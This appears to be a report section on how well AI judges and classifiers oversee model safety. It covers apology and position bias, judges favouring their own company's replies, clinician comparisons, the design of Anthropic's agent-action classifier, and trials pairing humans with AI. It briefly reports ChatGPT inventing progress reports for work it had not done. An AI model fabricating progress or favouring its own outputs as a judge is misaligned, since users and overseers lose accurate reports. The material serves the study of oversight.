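A high agreement score can hide weaknesses in an AI judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models by asking each to compare a reply with a copy that added an apology. The two were equally safe, so the right answer was a tie. The apology shifted one judge's preference towards the apologetic copy by up to 98%. Most of the others also favoured the apology, though one preferred replies without it and another nearly always recognised the tie.

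The effect was smaller in a more realistic test. Adding apologies to all of one model's replies shifted its win rate against a different model by up to 15 percentage points. Changing which reply came first shifted it by up to 29 points. Either effect could easily be larger than the real difference in safety between two good models.

Safe replies often contain an apology because models apologise when they refuse a request. A judge that has learned to look for apologies can therefore agree well with people on an ordinary test set. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement were not necessarily harder to mislead. Combining three judges with different biases reduced the problem, but the combination was still sensitive to apologies and to the order of the replies.

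These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also didn't show the edited replies to people, who may be swayed by politeness too. An evaluator can check both the current judge and human reviewers by changing an irrelevant feature of some test items and counting how often each changes their verdict. The test matters most if developers will train models on the judge's ratings, because the models could then learn to apologise rather than to be safe.

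### AI judges and clinicians on the same 50 answers

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a study from July 2026, tested whether chatbots notice that they lack information. The researcher deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply to each. A good reply would express uncertainty, point out the gap or ask a question. Four AI judges rated all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians rated 50 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model wrote each reply.

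The stricter clinician found 24 of the 50 replies overconfident. The table shows how many of those 24 each of the other raters also flagged.

| Rater | Replies called appropriate | Flagged, of the 24 the stricter clinician flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 15 |
| Second clinician | 70% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 7 |

All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both clinicians. The paper's broader conclusion that AI judges are more lenient than clinicians therefore depends partly on which clinician sets the standard. The study used only 50 replies and two clinicians, so it cannot show how far the result applies elsewhere.

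Even on the 31 replies that all four judges approved, the stricter clinician disagreed with about a quarter of the verdicts.

The study also found signs that judges favour models from their own company. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After adjusting for that, a gap of about 10 points remained, which was not significant on its own. Across all four companies, the tendency was only just significant (p = 0.04).

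The choice of judge still changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 came second of the four models when it was the only judge and third when judges from other companies rated it. The study had one model per company, so the cause could be a familiar writing style rather than the company itself. Either way, evaluators can avoid the problem by not using a model as the sole judge of its own replies.

### Oversight includes more than rating fixed items

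A judge that has passed every test on a fixed set may still meet cases unlike those in the set. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge replies in 12 South Asian languages, and 18 bilingual people labelled 3,000 of the replies to check it. The judge's kappa with their labels was about 0.64, close to the 0.67 between people. The researchers needed a new human panel to establish this good result, and a company would need another for the next new language or product.

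Judges can also help people find new kinds of failure. OpenAI used AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT was the cause. Sheahan reports that these conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background and then invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

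Missing context causes a different kind of mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the Claude Code classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page can lead the classifier to approve something through persuasion. As a result, the classifier can't always determine whether the job an agent is about to cancel is the one the user meant, although the user would often know.

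An overseer also has to know when to hand a decision to a person. In the system Anthropic describes, a person takes over after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the program stops if nobody is available. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proposes a more selective approach, in which an AI scores most items and people label some, for example to certify that policy violations stay below a set rate. An evaluator should test the handover by checking whether the cases the judge keeps are the ones it gets right.

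Finally, someone has to be able to change the criterion. Like the psychiatrists who rated AI replies about mental health, the two clinicians may have been following different policies, with one wanting chatbots to ask questions before giving advice and the other accepting cautious advice straight away. Someone has to choose between those policies. The Cisco researchers would let AI models apply the definitions and would treat disagreement between models as a sign that a definition has gaps, but people would decide what each category should mean.

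*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) goes further and holds that expert ratings remain the standard in areas that involve value judgments, such as safety. That is a good reason to give experts the final say on what "unsafe" means, but it doesn't show that they apply their definition more consistently than an LLM judge would. A company could reasonably leave the final say with people and have the LLM judge do most of the rating.

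### Test people, the judge and both together

A trial is the most direct way to choose between these arrangements. A company could randomly assign batches of conversations to people alone, the judge alone, or both together. Reviewers would work at their normal pace and volume. Unsafe conversations would be about as rare as usual, including some that the company planted and whose true labels it knows. The company would then compare catches, false alarms and hours of work for each kind of harm.

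In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind on 3,957 test items, including deceptive replies, biased answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each item.

| | Share of items |
|---|---|
| People right | 62.5% |
| AI right (Anthropic's Sonnet) | 65.3% |
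| At least one of them right | 78.0% |

People corrected the AI on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect method of choosing between the person and the AI on each item would beat the AI alone by 12.7 percentage points. Adding a second AI model would help less, because the models' errors overlapped more with each other's than with people's.

None of the methods they tested came close to 78%. They tried 260 ways of choosing automatically between the human and AI answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Even with the best-scoring rule for each setup, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. The models' stated confidence was only a moderate guide to whether they were right.

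Help from AI barely changed people's overall accuracy. In one method, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. With either method, people became better at confirming correct answers but worse at catching mistakes. Their accuracy on items that the AI got wrong fell from about 36% to about 21%.

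People's accuracy on unsafe plans by AI agents fell by a smaller but still worrying amount, from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of the change. They also chose tasks that AI models found hard, which lowers the AI's score and gives people more to correct than they might have in ordinary use.

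Jain and colleagues had more success with fact-checking, especially when people saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest trying this approach on safety tasks, or asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

The order of work matters too. We can return to the 100,000 conversations and assume that the judge's and people's errors are independent.

| Process | Unsafe ones caught | False alarms | Conversations people read |
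|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 85 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Judge alone | 95 | 2,000 | None |
| People check what the judge flags | 81 | 10 | 2,100 |
| Either one can flag | 99 | 2,500 | 100,000 |

Having people check the judge's flags removes nearly all the false alarms and takes about 2% of the reading, but it catches fewer unsafe conversations than people or the judge would alone. Accepting a flag from either one catches almost all the unsafe conversations, but people still have to do all the reading. If reviewers defer to the judge, as the people in the study by Shi and colleagues seem to have done, having them check its flags becomes more like using the judge alone. It would then catch as many as 95 unsafe conversations, but the false alarms would rise towards 2,000.
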